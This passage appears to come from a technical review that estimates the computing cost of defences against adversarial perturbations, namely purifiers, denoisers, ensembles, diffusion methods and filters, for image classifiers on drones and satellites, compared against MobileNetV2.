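Purifiers require a lot of computation even when they have few parameters, because they must output a full-size image and so usually do much of their processing at full resolution. A scene classifier shrinks the image early and does most of its processing on a coarse grid.

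MobileNetV2 uses about 300 million multiplications for a 224×224 image, or roughly 6,000 per pixel. One ordinary 3×3 layer with 26 input and 26 output channels, run at full resolution, uses about as many (9 × 26 × 26 = 6,084 per pixel). A purifier with more than one such layer therefore uses more multiplications than the network it protects.

The ordinary denoisers that Xu and colleagues tested include DnCNN, which in its standard form has 15 inner layers of 64 channels. It has only about 0.56 million parameters, a sixth as many as MobileNetV2, but needs about 28 billion multiplications per image.

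The table compares the estimated computation needed for one 224×224 image. The diffusion estimate generously assumes that each of 100 steps needs no more computation than one pass through DnCNN.

| System | Operations (billions) | Cost relative to MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 alone | 0.3 | 1 |
| MobileNetV2 run twice, to compare filtered and unfiltered images | 0.6 | 2 |
| MobileNetV2 and a small transformer, ViT-Tiny/16 | 1.5 | 5 |
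| DnCNN, then MobileNetV2 | 28 | 94 |
| Six-network ensemble of Lu and colleagues | 102 | 340 |
| 100 diffusion steps, then MobileNetV2 | 2,800 | 9,300 |

The six-network ensemble also has about 560 million parameters, which take up 2 gigabytes. Lu and colleagues suggest replacing its members with lighter networks such as MobileNet and ViT-Tiny. A pair like that would need about five times as much computation as MobileNetV2 alone. Many drones could handle this, but nobody has shown that combining two small networks protects against attacks as well as combining six large ones.

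A purifier could also use less computation. Ten depthwise-separable layers with 16 channels each would need about 4,000 multiplications per pixel, two-thirds as many as MobileNetV2. It is an open question whether such a small network could remove a perturbation, let alone withstand an adaptive attack.

Simple filters are the only kind of input cleaning that adds almost no computing time. On an ordinary processor in a Google data centre, Mukta and colleagues measured 0.02 milliseconds for rounding and 0.74 for JPEG compression, compared with 390 for a pass through MobileNetV2. They also describe their detection scheme as computationally light because the filters are fast, but it needs a second pass through the classifier, which would double the 390 milliseconds.

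Khalili and colleagues timed purification on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, which a drone could carry. Purification added from about 4 to more than 50 times the time that classification alone took. LightPure was the fastest method, about ten times faster than an earlier diffusion purifier. But it has 45.6 million parameters, 53 times as many as the 0.86-million-parameter classifier it protected on CIFAR-10. It takes up 174 megabytes, while CloudScout's weights had to fit within 5 megabytes.

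Those CIFAR-10 images were also only 32×32 pixels. A 224×224 tile has 49 times as many pixels, so the same purifier would need roughly 49 times as much computation. This supports the view in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) that step-by-step diffusion is impractical for real-time defence.

An operator could reduce the average computation by purifying only suspicious tiles. If a detector sent 1% of tiles to DnCNN, the purifier would add about 0.9 times MobileNetV2's computation on average. A 5% false-alarm rate would raise this to nearly five times. Purifying images on the ground would avoid the onboard limit, but it can't correct a decision the satellite has already made, such as deleting a tile.

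Hardware tests have not yet gone beyond development boards. Bouhlal and Brust ran their detection system for ship images on a Jetson Orin, while the purifiers and ensembles built for overhead images ran on desktop or server graphics cards. None of these experiments measured the power a defence would draw on a working drone or satellite.
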